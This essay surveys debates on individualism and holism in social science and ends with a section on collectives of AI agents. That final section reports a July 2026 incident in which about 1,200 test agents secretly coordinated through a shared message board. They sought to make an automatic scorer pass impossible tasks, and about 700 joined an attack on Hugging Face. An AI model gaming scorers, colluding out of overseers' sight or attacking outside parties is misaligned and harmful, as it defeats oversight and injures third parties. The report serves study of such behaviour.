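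Zahle developed a reply to Kincaid on these lines in 2003. She argued that whether the argument succeeds depends on how richly an individualist may describe people. If he may mention only their movements and simple feelings, he will probably find nothing that all churches share. If he may mention what they believe about God and whose authority they accept, he might find a single description that covers the cathedral and the flat. If he may also mention social roles, he can say that a church consists of clergy and worshippers who belong to it, but a holist will object that his description of the people already refers to the church.

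Zahle's reply shows that Kincaid and Sawyer need more than a list of varied examples. They would have to show that no description of intermediate richness fits all the examples, which is harder for churches than for revolutions. But an individualist still has to find such a description, and nobody has done this for most of the terms social scientists use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many philosophers of science now reject Nagel's account of reduction, which weakens an argument that assumes it.

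Even if the argument succeeds, it is a defense of social theories rather than of social explanations of particular events. When a church loses half its members, someone can try to explain the loss by what those members thought and did, whatever churches elsewhere are like. Holists have to show that this explanation leaves something out.

### Pettit's two questions

Supervenience doesn't explain why people act as they do. If a mysterious social force made people march to war against their will, individuals would still be doing the marching, and facts about individuals might still fix all the social facts. In *The Common Mind* (1993), Pettit asked whether any such force exists, and distinguished this from the question of whether people could think at all without one another. A year earlier, he and the philosopher Frank Jackson had complained, in an essay discussed in *Atomism versus holism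 in social ontology*, that people commonly conflate the two questions.

Pettit called someone who believes that social forces *override* or *outflank* people's own reasons a *collectivist*, and someone who denies it an *individualist*. Take a country in which about a hundred people kill themselves every year. If social forces override people's reasons, they push a hundred people to suicide even when those people's own beliefs and desires give them every reason to live. If social forces outflank people's reasons, each of the hundred acts from despair, but social forces ensure that enough people despair each year to make up the number.

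There is little evidence for overriding. A steady suicide rate doesn't support it, since many independent decisions can also produce a steady total. To support it, a collectivist would have to find cases in which people's actions stop following from their desires and beliefs in the usual way just when a social law requires it.

Outflanking is more plausible but less threatening. Suppose owners dismiss any manager who neglects profit. An economist can then predict that most firms will have managers who pursue profit, whoever those managers are. Each manager still acts for his own reasons, and someone with other aims could act on them until he lost his job. In his chapter of Zahle and Collin's volume, Pettit distinguishes doctrines of this kind from those of "anti-individualists proper", who believe in overriding, and argues that social laws don't threaten individual autonomy.

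The second question is about what people need in order to think. Everyone accepts that a baby needs other people to feed it and talk to it. Atomists hold that this dependence is only causal, so that a mind with the same abilities could in principle have developed alone. Holists, in Pettit's sense, hold that relations to other people are part of what it is to be able to think as humans do, much as being a mayor partly consists in having a certain relation to a town. (This is not methodological holism, which is a view about explanation.)

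Pettit defended holism with an argument about following rules, a subject he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein:

1. To think that something is a game, a child must be trying to apply the word or concept correctly. She is following a rule that covers indefinitely many cases.
2. She has seen only a few examples, such as chess, tag and football, and these fit many different rules.
3. She finds herself inclined to go on in a certain way, and this inclination picks out one of the rules for her.
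4. She must also be able to get it wrong, or there would be no rule to follow. So she can't treat every inclination she has as correct.
5. She distinguishes mistakes from correct responses by comparing her responses with other people's. When they disagree, she assumes that something has misled one of them, and tries to find out what.

The last step is the weakest, because a child alone on an island could compare what she is inclined to say today with what she was inclined to say yesterday, and look for the source of any disagreement. Pettit accepted that a solitary thinker might follow rules in this way, but thought that nobody else could then know which rules she was following. In human life, we can usually tell what others are thinking about and correct them. So his holism is a claim about the kind of thinking that people actually do, which is easier to defend than a claim about every possible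 thinker.

Since the two questions are separate, there are four possible combinations. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| | Atomism: people could think without social relations | Holism: people need social relations to think |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individualism: people's own reasons prevail | Hobbes's men, who spring up like mushrooms, set up a state because each sees an advantage in it | People can reason only because they deal with one another, but then they act for their own reasons |
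| Collectivism: social forces get the better of people's reasons | Each person could think perfectly well alone, but in a nation or a crowd a collective force takes over | The spirit of a people forms its members' minds and also decides what they will do |

Pettit is both an individualist and a holist. Language illustrates how the two views are compatible, since a speaker needs other speakers to have a language, but they don't choose her sentences for her.

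Pettit's individualism excludes much less than Watkins's did. It rules out only a force that takes over people's actions, and it sets no limit on what an explanation may mention. His holism counts against some individualists' hope of tracing society back to people whose thoughts do not depend on it. It does not count against Weber's individualism, because Weber never had that hope.

### What an unemployment rate adds

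In *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, Jackson and Pettit (1992) argued that a more detailed explanation is not always better. On their view, even if people always act for their own reasons, the best explanation of a social event need not describe those people and reasons as fully as possible. By "ecumenism" they meant accepting both detailed and broader explanations. They found the opposing assumption, that more detail is always better, in Elster.

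One of their examples was a sealed glass of water that cracked when heated. Particular molecules struck a particular spot and broke it. But the glass would have cracked even if those molecules had been elsewhere, because the water was boiling and other molecules would have struck with enough force. Jackson and Pettit called "the water was boiling" a *program explanation*. The boiling ensures that some molecules or other will crack the glass but is not itself a further impact, roughly as a program ensures that a computer will produce a result without being one of the electrical events inside it.

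Jackson and Pettit explained a rise in crime in the same way. Suppose a factory closes, a thousand people lose their jobs, and thirty of them take up burglary. We could explain the burglaries by describing the thirty, who were short of money, had time on their hands and saw no prospect of work. We could also say that unemployment raised crime. They held that these explanations carry different information. The first identifies which of the possible outcomes actually happened, while the second conveys that crime would have risen anyway. If Tom, one of the thirty, had found another job, someone else would have missed out on it and might have turned to burglary.

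A mayor who reads only the thirty biographies might conclude that she could have prevented the burglaries by helping those thirty people. If Jackson and Pettit are right about the town, she would be wrong, and she could have learned this from the broader explanation.

But whether they are right depends on the town. Perhaps all thirty belonged to a gang, and the leader recruited the others only because he had lost his own job. If he had kept it, there would have been no burglaries. "Unemployment raised crime" would then be misleading, because the same rise in unemployment among slightly different people would have had no such effect. So we can't learn from the form of an explanation whether the outcome would have happened anyway. We need evidence, perhaps from comparing towns where factories closed.

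An individualist can also convey the extra information by saying that when a thousand people in this town lose their jobs, about thirty take up burglary, whoever they are. This describes anonymous individuals, as Watkins allowed, and would be just as useful a warning to the mayor. Jackson and Pettit could reply that "a thousand people lose their jobs" is a rise in unemployment, and holists usually count such statistics as social phenomena. But then the disagreement is about how to classify a statistic. Their argument shows that we often need to know what would have happened if other people had been involved, and that a list of names doesn't convey this, but it doesn't show that only social terms can convey it.

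In *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 2*, Mäki (2002) makes the related objection that Jackson and Pettit fail to distinguish different kinds of detail and overlook explanations that are about individuals and also trace a causal process. An explanation can be detailed in one way and sparse in another. For example, a model of a typical job-seeker who weighs wages against the risk of prison leaves out everyone's name and history, but it gives more detail about how unemployment leads to crime than a correlation between the two rates does.

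The philosophers Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel objected that the kind of information people need depends on their purposes, much as Garfinkel had said that what counts as a good explanation depends on the question. A detective investigating one burglary, for example, gains nothing from learning that someone else would have committed it if the burglar hadn't. This objection is more a reason for ecumenism than against it, since it counts only against the claim that social science needs holist explanations whatever questions social scientists are asking.

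### Too many parties in Copenhagen

Jackson and Pettit didn't provide a general test for when a social explanation is the right one. List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, tried to do so. They accepted that political events result from what individuals think and do, but argued that we need a holist explanation when three conditions hold:

1. We can describe the situation at two levels, in terms of individuals and in terms of social properties that supervene on them.
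2. Many different arrangements of individuals could produce the same social property.
3. The social property would still have had its effect if a different arrangement had produced it.

The third condition matters most. Suppose a rumour spreads through a firm in which each person talks regularly to four others. Many patterns of friendship fit this description. In some of them, one woman is the only link between the two halves of the firm, and the rumour reaches the second half only if she repeats it. An explanation of the spread then has to mention her. If dozens of friendships link the two halves, the spread doesn't depend on any one person, and the number of connections explains it better. List and Spiekermann could therefore say that individualists and holists are each right about some cases.

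They defended the third condition with a definition of causation. One property causes another if it systematically makes a difference to it, meaning that the second is present if the first is present, and absent if the first is absent. They also used this definition to reply to the exclusion argument, according to which a social property causes nothing because the properties it supervenes on already cause all its supposed effects.

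Their example was the December 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, which ended without a binding treaty. They suggested that it failed partly because there were so many parties, with no common interest. The table applies their test to this cause and to the exact individuals who produced it.

| Possible cause | If it is present | If it is absent | Does it make the difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
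| Many parties with no common interest | The summit fails | The summit succeeds | Yes |
| These particular delegates, with exactly these attitudes | The summit fails | The summit still fails, because slightly different delegates would also have disagreed | No |

If the table is right, the social property caused the failure and the particular delegates didn't. But a claim in the first row is doubtful, because a small group with a common interest can also fail to agree, like the fishing crews who all want the stock to recover but keep fishing. The second row is also less certain than it looks. *Der Spiegel* blamed the failure on sabotage by China and India, and if different leaders of those countries would have accepted a treaty, then who was in charge did make a difference. List and Spiekermann meant the case only as an illustration, and we would need evidence about the negotiations to settle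 it.

Their choice of rival also makes the test too easy for the holist. A complete description of every delegate will nearly always fail it, because changing the smallest detail would make the description false without changing the outcome. An individualist can propose something less exact, such as that most of the delegates had instructions to reject terms on which others insisted. If that had been false, the summit might well have succeeded. So this description passes the test whenever the social one does, and it is about people and what they were trying to do. A holist may answer that "delegate" and "instructions" are social terms, which raises Zahle's question about churches again.

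Zahle's later argument that individualist explanations span several levels is a problem for the first condition. An individualist account of the summit might include one minister's ambition, a friendship between two negotiators and how a bloc of small countries coordinated its votes. These may not all belong to one level on which the number of parties supervenes. List and Spiekermann could compare any two descriptions without calling either *the* individual level, but their result would then no longer separate individualism from holism.

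Finally, some philosophers deny that causing something is the same as making a difference to it, because they think a cause must be connected to its effect by a physical process. They would say that the delegates caused the failure by refusing to sign, and that the number of parties only explains why so many refused. On either view, the organisers of the next summit would have the same reason to start with fewer countries.

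## Epstein on whether individuals fix the social facts (2009 onwards)

List and Spiekermann assumed that what individuals think and do fixes the social facts, as did nearly everyone else who argued about explanation. The philosopher Brian Epstein denied this in *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered* (2009) and at greater length in his book *The Ant Trap* (2015). He thinks that social facts also depend on things that aren't people, such as buildings, machines and plastic bins, though he doesn't believe in social forces or the spirit of a people.

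### A coffee company at three in the morning

Epstein uses Starbucks as an example. *is social science too anthropocentric?*, a blog post on his book, lists coffee beans, water, buildings, customers and rival coffee shops among the reasons the company is more than the people who work for it. Customers and rivals are people too, so they show only that facts about the employees aren't enough. Individualists can accept this, just as they accept that whether five people are a town council depends on the voters. The beans and buildings are a bigger problem for individualists because they aren't people.

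Suppose a coffee company owes £10 million and owns things worth £10.5 million. One night, while everyone connected with it is asleep, lightning destroys £1 million worth of its machines and stock. The company now owes more than it owns, so on a simple definition it is insolvent. In another possible world, the lightning strikes an empty field instead, and the company stays solvent. So far, everyone has thought and done the same things in both worlds, and has had the same relations to everyone else. Social facts therefore don't supervene on facts about individuals, even if we count every individual in the world.

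The difference between the two worlds is in the machine. An individualist might reply that a machine is worth only what people would pay for it, so its value is a fact about them. But people in both worlds would pay the same for a working machine, and the same for a burnt-out one. The company was also insolvent before anyone knew, so its insolvency doesn't depend on the beliefs people will form after the manager discovers the damage at nine o'clock. A court that later had to decide which payments the company made while insolvent would want to know when the lightning struck.

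The same goes for the failed town bank. If a burst pipe had destroyed the notes in its vault overnight, the bank couldn't have paid its depositors, whatever the townspeople did, believed and owed one another.

### What makes a piece of paper a dollar bill

Epstein later split the question of what social facts depend on into two. His simplest example uses the philosopher John Searle's account of money. Suppose a piece of paper is a dollar bill if the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing printed it. The first question is what makes a particular piece of paper a dollar bill, and the answer is that the Bureau printed it. The second is what makes this the rule for dollar bills, and Searle's answer is that Americans collectively accept it.

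In Epstein's terms, the fact that the Bureau printed this paper *grounds* the fact that it is a dollar bill. The rule is a *frame principle*, which states what it takes for something to be a dollar bill. Americans' acceptance of the rule *anchors* it, meaning that it puts the rule in place. Epstein uses dollars only as a toy example, because real money is more complicated. The table adds two more examples from *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?* (Epstein 2014), with the anchors that some theories would give.

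| Social fact | Grounds | Frame principle | Possible anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This paper is a dollar bill | The Bureau printed it | Bills that the Bureau prints are dollar bills | Americans collectively accept the rule |
| This can is a recycling bin | It is a large blue plastic can on the pavement | Large blue plastic cans on the pavement are recycling bins | Residents accept the rule and regularly treat blue cans this way |
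| Obama is President (in 2014) | He is at least 35, the Electoral College elected him, and he took the oath | Anyone who meets these conditions is President | The history of the Constitution and people's attitudes to it |

If someone paints the blue can black, it no longer meets the condition for being a recycling bin. If the residents instead adopt a new rule that recycling goes in green cans, the blue can stops being a recycling bin even though the can itself has not changed.

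Grounding is a closer connection than supervenience, because the grounds of a fact make it the case as well as varying with it. Epstein compares supervenience to an X-ray, which doctors use to diagnose a condition but which isn't the condition itself. The coffee company example uses supervenience in this way. The company's solvency can change while every fact about individuals stays the same, so those facts can't be all of the grounds of its solvency.

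Philosophers disagree about what anchors frame principles. David Hume thought rules about property and money are conventions, which people follow because each sees a common interest in doing so and that others do too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought a rule of law needs both a regular practice and a certain attitude to the rule. Epstein (2014) argues in *How Many Kinds of Glue Hold the Social World Together?* that no single method sets up all social categories. Guala objects in *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* that this pluralism is unjustified and results from an ambiguity between particular things, such as this bill, and types of thing, such as dollar bills in general. Epstein defends his pluralism in *Replies to Guala and Gallotti*.

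### Two individualisms that conflict

The claim that the social world is "just us" might mean two things. Ontological individualists hold that only facts about individuals ground social facts. Epstein uses the term *anchor individualism* for the view that only facts about individuals anchor frame principles. Searle's theory implies anchor individualism, because collective acceptance is a matter of what individuals think.

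Epstein points out that anyone who accepts either ontological or anchor individualism will probably have to reject the other, though people often conflate them. An anchor individualist typically thinks that our attitudes give a social status to things that aren't people. A recycling bin has its status because of us, but the fact that it is plastic is one of the grounds for its being a recycling bin. An ontological individualist can't accept that. She has to say either that facts about recycling bins aren't among the social facts she is talking about, or that having a blue plastic can outside my house is a fact about me.

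Epstein rejects both. He rejects anchor individualism because anchors are much more varied than Searle supposed. The anchors he lists for the category of war criminal include customs, court decisions, treaties and the physical records of statutes in codes of law. Suppose the only official copy of a law sets a speed limit of 80, and damp changes the 8 to a 3 before anyone reads it. If the official copy is decisive in that country, the limit is now 30, though nobody has thought or done anything different. An individualist will say that the ink matters only because people defer to it. That deference explains how the ink came to be an anchor, but not why the limit is 30 rather than 80, since people defer to the ink just as much whichever number it shows.

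This example is weaker than the coffee company, however, because many courts would correct the mistake and enforce what the legislature voted for. The decisive fact would then be about what some people did. So whether anchor individualism is false of speed limits depends on the legal system, whereas a company's solvency depends on material things whenever it owns any.

### Is anchoring a kind of grounding?

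In *Anchoring as Grounding* (2019), the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that anchors are simply more grounds. On this view, a piece of paper is a dollar bill both because the Bureau printed it and because Americans accept the rule. This view is natural, since the piece of paper wouldn't be money if nobody accepted the rule.

Epstein (2019), in *Anchoring versus Grounding*, replies with the case of Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general who stood trial for the Srebrenica massacre of 1995. His lawyers could argue that he never ordered the massacre, and the judges would then have to find out what he did. The lawyers could also argue that ordering a massacre isn't a war crime, and the judges would have to study treaties, customs and earlier decisions.

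Schaffer agrees that these are different questions. He denies that the answers involve two different relations, so Epstein needs a further argument. He gives one about imaginary situations:

1. Treaties, customs and court decisions are part of what makes Mladić a war criminal.
2. He would still have been a war criminal in a world where he did the same things but nobody had made any treaties or rules about war. (We can likewise ask whether Genghis Khan was a war criminal.)
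3. Whether someone in that world is a war criminal is a fact about that world, so other facts about that world must be enough to ground it.
4. The treaties and customs of our world therefore help to make him a war criminal there without being grounds. They must do so in some other way, which is anchoring.

Schaffer accepts the second step. As Epstein reports, he offers two ways of resisting the conclusion.

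One is to deny the third step by saying that "war criminal" contains a hidden reference to a rule. Being a war criminal then means being one *by our present rule*, just as whether someone in an imaginary world is taller than Schaffer depends partly on Schaffer's actual height. Epstein answers that being a war criminal or a lamp doesn't look like a relation to a rule. Schaffer would also have to say whose rule applies in each imaginary case, and Epstein thinks that our standards don't change from case to case. When we ask whether there were baristas in ancient Egypt, we use the same idea of a barista as we do in Italy.

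This is persuasive for lamps and baristas, but less so for many legal categories. A nineteen-year-old is old enough to buy beer in London but not in New York, and we do switch rules when she travels between them. "Old enough to buy beer" seems to contain the kind of hidden reference that Schaffer describes.

Schaffer's other option is to deny the first step, by saying that treaties only define the words "war criminal" and are no part of what makes Mladić one. Epstein replies that nobody simply laid down a definition of war crimes, because courts also rely on custom and earlier decisions. He adds that some social categories exist before they have a name. Most Americans refuse to eat dogs, rats and most insects, and he calls such things "un-American food". The taboo existed before he invented the phrase, so it can't depend on a definition. He thinks there would be plenty of un-American food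 even in a world inhabited only by rats.

The example counts against the idea that definitions explain everything, but it supports Schaffer's first option, because "un-American food" most obviously means food that *Americans* reject. According to Epstein, Schaffer no longer thinks the appeal to definitions is the best reply. The philosopher Asya Passinsky had pointed out to them that this reply would prevent Schaffer from counting legal categories, race and gender as socially constructed.

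The philosopher Katherine Hawley rejects the second step, which both men accept. In *Comments on Brian Epstein's The Ant Trap* (2017), she advises Epstein to give up the distinction between grounding and anchoring because it isn't crucial to his project. She is right that his case against ontological individualism doesn't need it. Whether or not anchors are grounds, blue plastic is among the grounds of a recycling bin, so facts about individuals aren't enough to ground it.

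The dispute matters more to anchor individualists. If Schaffer is right, they can't say that the attitudes behind a rule and the plastic that satisfies it have different kinds of role. Both would be grounds, so the claim that only individuals are grounds would be false of bins. The dispute also matters to the theory of possibility, because Epstein thinks we need to distinguish the possibility that other things happened under our rules from the possibility that we had other rules.

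### Adding things to people

An individualist can fall back on the view, which some already held, that people and material things together fix the social facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the common view is that individuals and their properties, and sometimes material artefacts, determine social phenomena. Zahle and Collin report a disagreement about whether a description of individuals may include the objects they use and their physical surroundings.

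Epstein thinks some widening is fair, since people can't trade without goods or talk without something to carry the sound. But he criticises Hodgson for moving too quickly from the fact that social life involves relations to the conclusion that individuals alone aren't enough. If Bob is six feet tall and Carol is five feet eight, then Bob is four inches taller, and this relation adds nothing to the facts about their separate heights. An individualist therefore has to say exactly which relations and things she is adding, and why.

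An individualist also has to limit what counts as a fact about an individual. When Spain was close to defaulting on its debts in 2012, everyone in the world had the property of living at a time when Spain was close to default. If that property counts as a fact about each person, then every social fact is a fact about every individual, and ontological individualism becomes trivially true.

In *Ontological Individualism Reconsidered*, Epstein argues that even people's practices and the things around them don't fix all the social facts. *Supervenience and the social* (2015) also stresses that he has more in mind than the physical surroundings in which people act. If the coffee company owns a warehouse that nobody has visited for a month, lightning could strike it and make the company insolvent with nobody nearby. To cover such cases, an individualist would have to include material things wherever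 they are. Epstein objects that her thesis then becomes equivalent to physicalism, the view that physical facts fix all the others, and is no longer about individuals in particular.

This is a fair complaint about the name, but it leaves most of what individualists cared about intact. They wanted to deny that a society is a separate being over and above its members, and a burnt-out espresso machine doesn't show that it is one. Pettit's individualism isn't affected either, because lightning doesn't make people act against their own reasons. Individualists do lose the claim that society consists only of people and their relations, along with any argument that starts from that claim.

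An individualist could also count fewer facts as social, instead of adding to the facts that fix them. Guala (2022), in *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, accepts Epstein's strict definition of individualism but replies that his arguments depend on counting too much as social. This reply may work for recycling bins, which few theories in social science are about. Solvency is harder to exclude, because economists often study it. An individualist might say that they study it because of what creditors and managers do when a company can't pay, which begins only when somebody finds out, but what the manager finds out at nine o'clock still depends on the machines.

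### What this means for explanation

Epstein regards ontological individualism as at least a first step towards explanatory individualism. If facts about people are all there is to a mob, they may be enough to explain it. But if there is more to a company's finances than facts about people, those facts alone are very unlikely to explain them. Anchor individualism doesn't remove this problem. Even if the rule for recycling bins depends only on our attitudes, an explanation of why there is a bin outside a particular house will probably have to include facts about plastic as well as people.

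Explanatory individualism is therefore false if we take it literally. This was clear without Epstein's argument, because an explanation of a famine may have to mention a drought. But few individualists meant to exclude droughts. Popper included moving cars in his model of a man crossing the road, and Watkins included people's resources in his rock-bottom explanations. Individualists could restate their thesis as the claim that facts about people and material things can explain every social phenomenon. Epstein's examples don't refute that version, and they don't support methodological holism either, since lightning and espresso machines aren't social phenomena.

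If Epstein is right, methodological individualists lose a little more. The inference from what society consists of to how to explain it was already weak, and it would also have a false premise. But according to *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, almost nobody now thinks the ontological thesis can support the methodological one.

The rule itself also needs changing. Suppose two coffee chains have equally careful managers and equally loyal customers, but one goes bankrupt because lightning hit its warehouse. A researcher who accepted only explanations in terms of individuals would have to keep looking for a difference in what the managers thought or did, even though there may be none.

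## Group agents and collectives of AI systems (2011–2026)

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some statements about what companies want are literally true. They also held that the attitudes of a group's members determine the group's attitudes. Their theory is now relevant to artificial intelligence because developers run large numbers of AI systems at once, and some of these systems have organised themselves in ways nobody planned.

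### Three conditions for agency

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on the book and gives three conditions that an agent must meet:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

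None of these conditions mentions consciousness or a brain. A bank could meet them if its accounts record how things stand, its directors set targets for it, and its staff act on both. List argues that some groups really are agents:

1. We can't make sense of what certain organised groups do without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, explain a firm's decisions by its pursuit of profit.
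2. If we have to attribute a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property.
3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups are agents.

The argument doesn't cover every group. We gain nothing by treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent. Workers on strike cooperate and may share an intention, but List thinks only the individual workers are agents.

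The first step of List's argument is the weakest. Macroeconomists find it convenient to model a nation as one household, but nobody infers that nations are households. The argument works only if there are groups that we can't explain as well by describing their members.

### A board that believes what its directors reject

List and Pettit's best examples are votes on linked questions. Suppose a bank's three directors agree that it should cap withdrawals if and only if the run will continue tomorrow and nobody will lend it cash.

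| | Will the run continue? | Are lenders refusing? | Should the bank cap withdrawals? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brian | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the three majority votes contradict one another. Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, describes the same pattern among judges and suggests that it arises because people who vote the same way on one question often have different reasons, which lead them to vote differently on the next.

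To act consistently, the board has to overrule one of the majorities. If it votes on the first two questions and derives the answer to the third, it will conclude that the bank should cap withdrawals, although two of its three directors think it should not. Now suppose the cap must also be legal, and each director doubts a different one of the three conditions. Each condition would pass by two votes to one, so the board would impose a cap that all three directors consider a mistake.

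The example also shows how individuals can determine a group's view indirectly. Suppose Brian agrees with Clara that the run is over and that lenders are refusing. The directors' opinions about the cap are the same as before, one in favour and two against, but the board now concludes that the run is over and that no cap is necessary. So the procedure and the directors' opinions on all the questions, not just the cap, together determine the board's view of the cap. List therefore holds that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes but may be irreducible to them.

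This irreducibility is modest, because anyone who knows the directors' answers and the procedure can work out what the board will decide. The example is therefore compatible with explanatory individualism, but it refutes the view that statements about a board's beliefs are only shorthand for what most of its members believe. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, attributes a similar view to H. D. Lewis, who argued shortly after the Second World War that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts.

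### Rovane's objection

In a summary of his research, *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that good social science often has to attribute intentional states to groups, but that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. He and Pettit thus combine realism about group agents with ontological individualism. They also think that people remain individual agents when they belong to a group agent, a claim that Rovane calls metaphysical individualism. She argues that it doesn't fit with their realism:

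1. When a group reasons as a single agent, some of its members' thoughts and actions make up the group's thoughts and actions.
2. Those thoughts proceed from the group's point of view and answer to the group's reasons.
3. What remains of each member's point of view is therefore smaller than a whole human life.
4. So people who achieve rational unity as a group tend to lose some of it as individuals.

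She concludes that there are no natural persons. On her view, all agents exist only through effort and will, whether they are groups, human beings or parts of human beings.

The third step seems too strong for an ordinary board. Brian can apply the cap while thinking his colleagues are wrong, just as someone can keep a promise he regrets. He takes the board's decision as a reason to act, but it is one of his own reasons, and he weighs it against others. Rovane could reply that a board of this kind hasn't achieved the unity she means. She uses her account as a standard rather than as a realistic model of very large groups, so the further a group falls short of it, the less reason we have to call the group an agent.

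Her objection doesn't affect ontological individualism, because even on her account, the thoughts that belong to a group's point of view occur in its members' brains.

### Agency as successful prediction

List suggests that we can regard group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware, rather than on electronic hardware as in a robot. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that something is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. List regards such predictive success as evidence that something is an agent, not as what makes it one.

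In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) take a position closer to Dennett's. They define a collective agent as a group whose joint behaviour we can predict by assuming that the group rationally pursues a goal. They don't claim that this is all there is to agency, but the definition lets them state the idea mathematically.

They first define a single agent. Let *p* be its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let *c* describe how everything else in the system works. In the version they mainly use, it is an agent with goal *U* if, whatever *c* is, it adopts a policy that does at least as well as any alternative *p′*:

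E(U | p, c) ≥ E(U | p′, c)

By this definition, a stone is an agent that is indifferent to everything, because every policy does equally well when *U* is constant. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if some change in *c* would lead it to adopt a different policy.

They then compare a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which the group is one agent. We can change something in the detailed model and summarise the result, or translate the change into the simpler model and observe the result there. If the two results always match, the simpler model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one. This test is more demanding than fitting past behaviour, because the simpler model must also correctly predict what would happen if things were different.

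Their first example is a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. One part, the actor, chooses actions to maximise the reward that another part, the critic, predicts. The critic aims only to predict accurately. Suppose the program chooses routes for a delivery van, and route A earns a reward of 3 and route B earns 5. An accurate critic predicts these numbers, and the actor picks B. If roadworks reduce B's reward to 1, the critic revises its prediction and the actor switches to A. The pair pursues the actual reward, although neither part has it as a goal. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for programs that make a single choice, a model with one reward-maximising agent is a valid abstraction of the pair. This explains why the whole system seems to have an incentive to influence the state of the world that determines the reward, although a standard analysis of the two parts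 had implied that neither does.

Their second example is a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen weighs the benefits of pollution in her own country against the harm from total world pollution, and each country uses some voting method to decide how much to pollute. The researchers changed citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. The baseline in the table is the prediction that the change has no effect.

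| Voting method | How a country chooses its level | Error when each country is one agent | Baseline error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | It maximises the total value that citizens report, and charges them in a way that rewards honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | It takes the middle preference | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

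Under the random dictator method, a single rational citizen makes each decision, yet the country behaves least like an agent. How closely a country resembles an agent therefore depends on how the method combines its members' preferences. However, the simulation is only a proof of concept. The one-agent model still needed information about individuals, because to make its predictions it had to learn how changes in citizens' preferences affect the country's.

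They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in the simpler model if two conditions hold. The first is that every member has a fixed policy, which would stay the same however the rest of the system worked. The second is that the model preserves every distinction in the information on which the group's decision depends. For example, a row of traffic lights on fixed timers can't form an agent that tries to prevent jams.

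The paper's main argument doesn't settle what the result implies for systems built on language models. If nobody retrains such a system while it is working, we could say that its policy is fixed and that it acts differently only because it reads different messages. The result would then rule out group agency in a model of the system that includes all those messages, but not in a simpler model that leaves most of them out, so whether the group is an agent would depend partly on how much detail we include.

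### What each individualism would have to assume

No version of individualism excludes group agents without a further premise. Neither List nor Jørgensen and colleagues test these premises on groups of AI systems, so conclusions about such groups are extrapolations.

Ontological individualism excludes group agents only if we add that an agent can't consist of other agents, which the thesis doesn't imply. If the directors' opinions and their procedure fix what the board decides, then its decisions are among the social facts that individuals fix. List argues that people influence an AI system's attitudes but don't fix them, just as parents influence their adult children. So if "individuals" means people, they don't fix what a collective of AI systems does. If we count AI systems as individuals, ontological individualism covers their collectives about as well as it covers human ones, though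 the machines that store their messages raise the same difficulty as the espresso machines in Epstein's coffee company.

If *explanatory individualism* is right and facts about a group's members explain what it does, we lose one reason for believing in group agents, but the group may still have aims. The reason we lose is List's argument, which depends on our being unable to do without group agents in explanations. If the directors' answers and procedure explain the cap, for example, we may not need the board's beliefs. But cells in Anna's brain may explain everything she does, and she still has aims. Mentioning a group's aim may also be useful when different members would have produced the same result, which is the kind of case List and Spiekermann's conditions pick out. None of this changes when the members are AI systems, although their individual behavior may be easier to explain, because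 investigators can often read a log of each one's actions.

Weber's individualism does exclude group agents, because its premise is that only individual persons act with a meaning we can understand. Manuel Velasquez, as summarised by Fourie, defends a similar claim about corporations. He thinks beliefs and purposes literally exist only in conscious minds, and we can attribute them to a corporation only "as if" it had them. This gives us a reason to treat Anna as an agent but her bank as one only in a manner of speaking. But if AI systems aren't conscious, they also have purposes only in the "as if" sense, so Velasquez's distinction gives us no reason to treat the members of an AI collective, rather than the collective itself, as agents. Either there are no real agents in the collective, or we need some other reason to prefer the members. If AI systems are conscious, his argument applies to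 them as it does to people. Weber's own test was whether we can understand an action. We can often follow an AI system's stated reasons, but sometimes we can follow a group's as well.

*Institutional individualism* excludes group agents by Agassi's rule that only people have aims, and that an institution has one only when people give it one. An AI system resembles an institution under this rule because people give it its tasks. An institutional individualist who says that the systems in a collective have aims of their own, but that the collective has none, must therefore explain why aims that come from people belong to the systems. He might say that a system turns its task into plans that nobody assigned. But a collective could do that too, so he would still need to explain why only the individual systems have aims of their own.

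### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

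The agents soon developed conventions. One agent would "own" a shared file, and the others could post HOLD to ask everyone to wait, or VETO to block a plan. In one team, a file that agent B owned disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because the team had agreed that only one agent should write it. D considered how long another agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D. Other agents were less careful. One allowed its peers about forty seconds to veto a high-stakes plan, and many ignored a hold.

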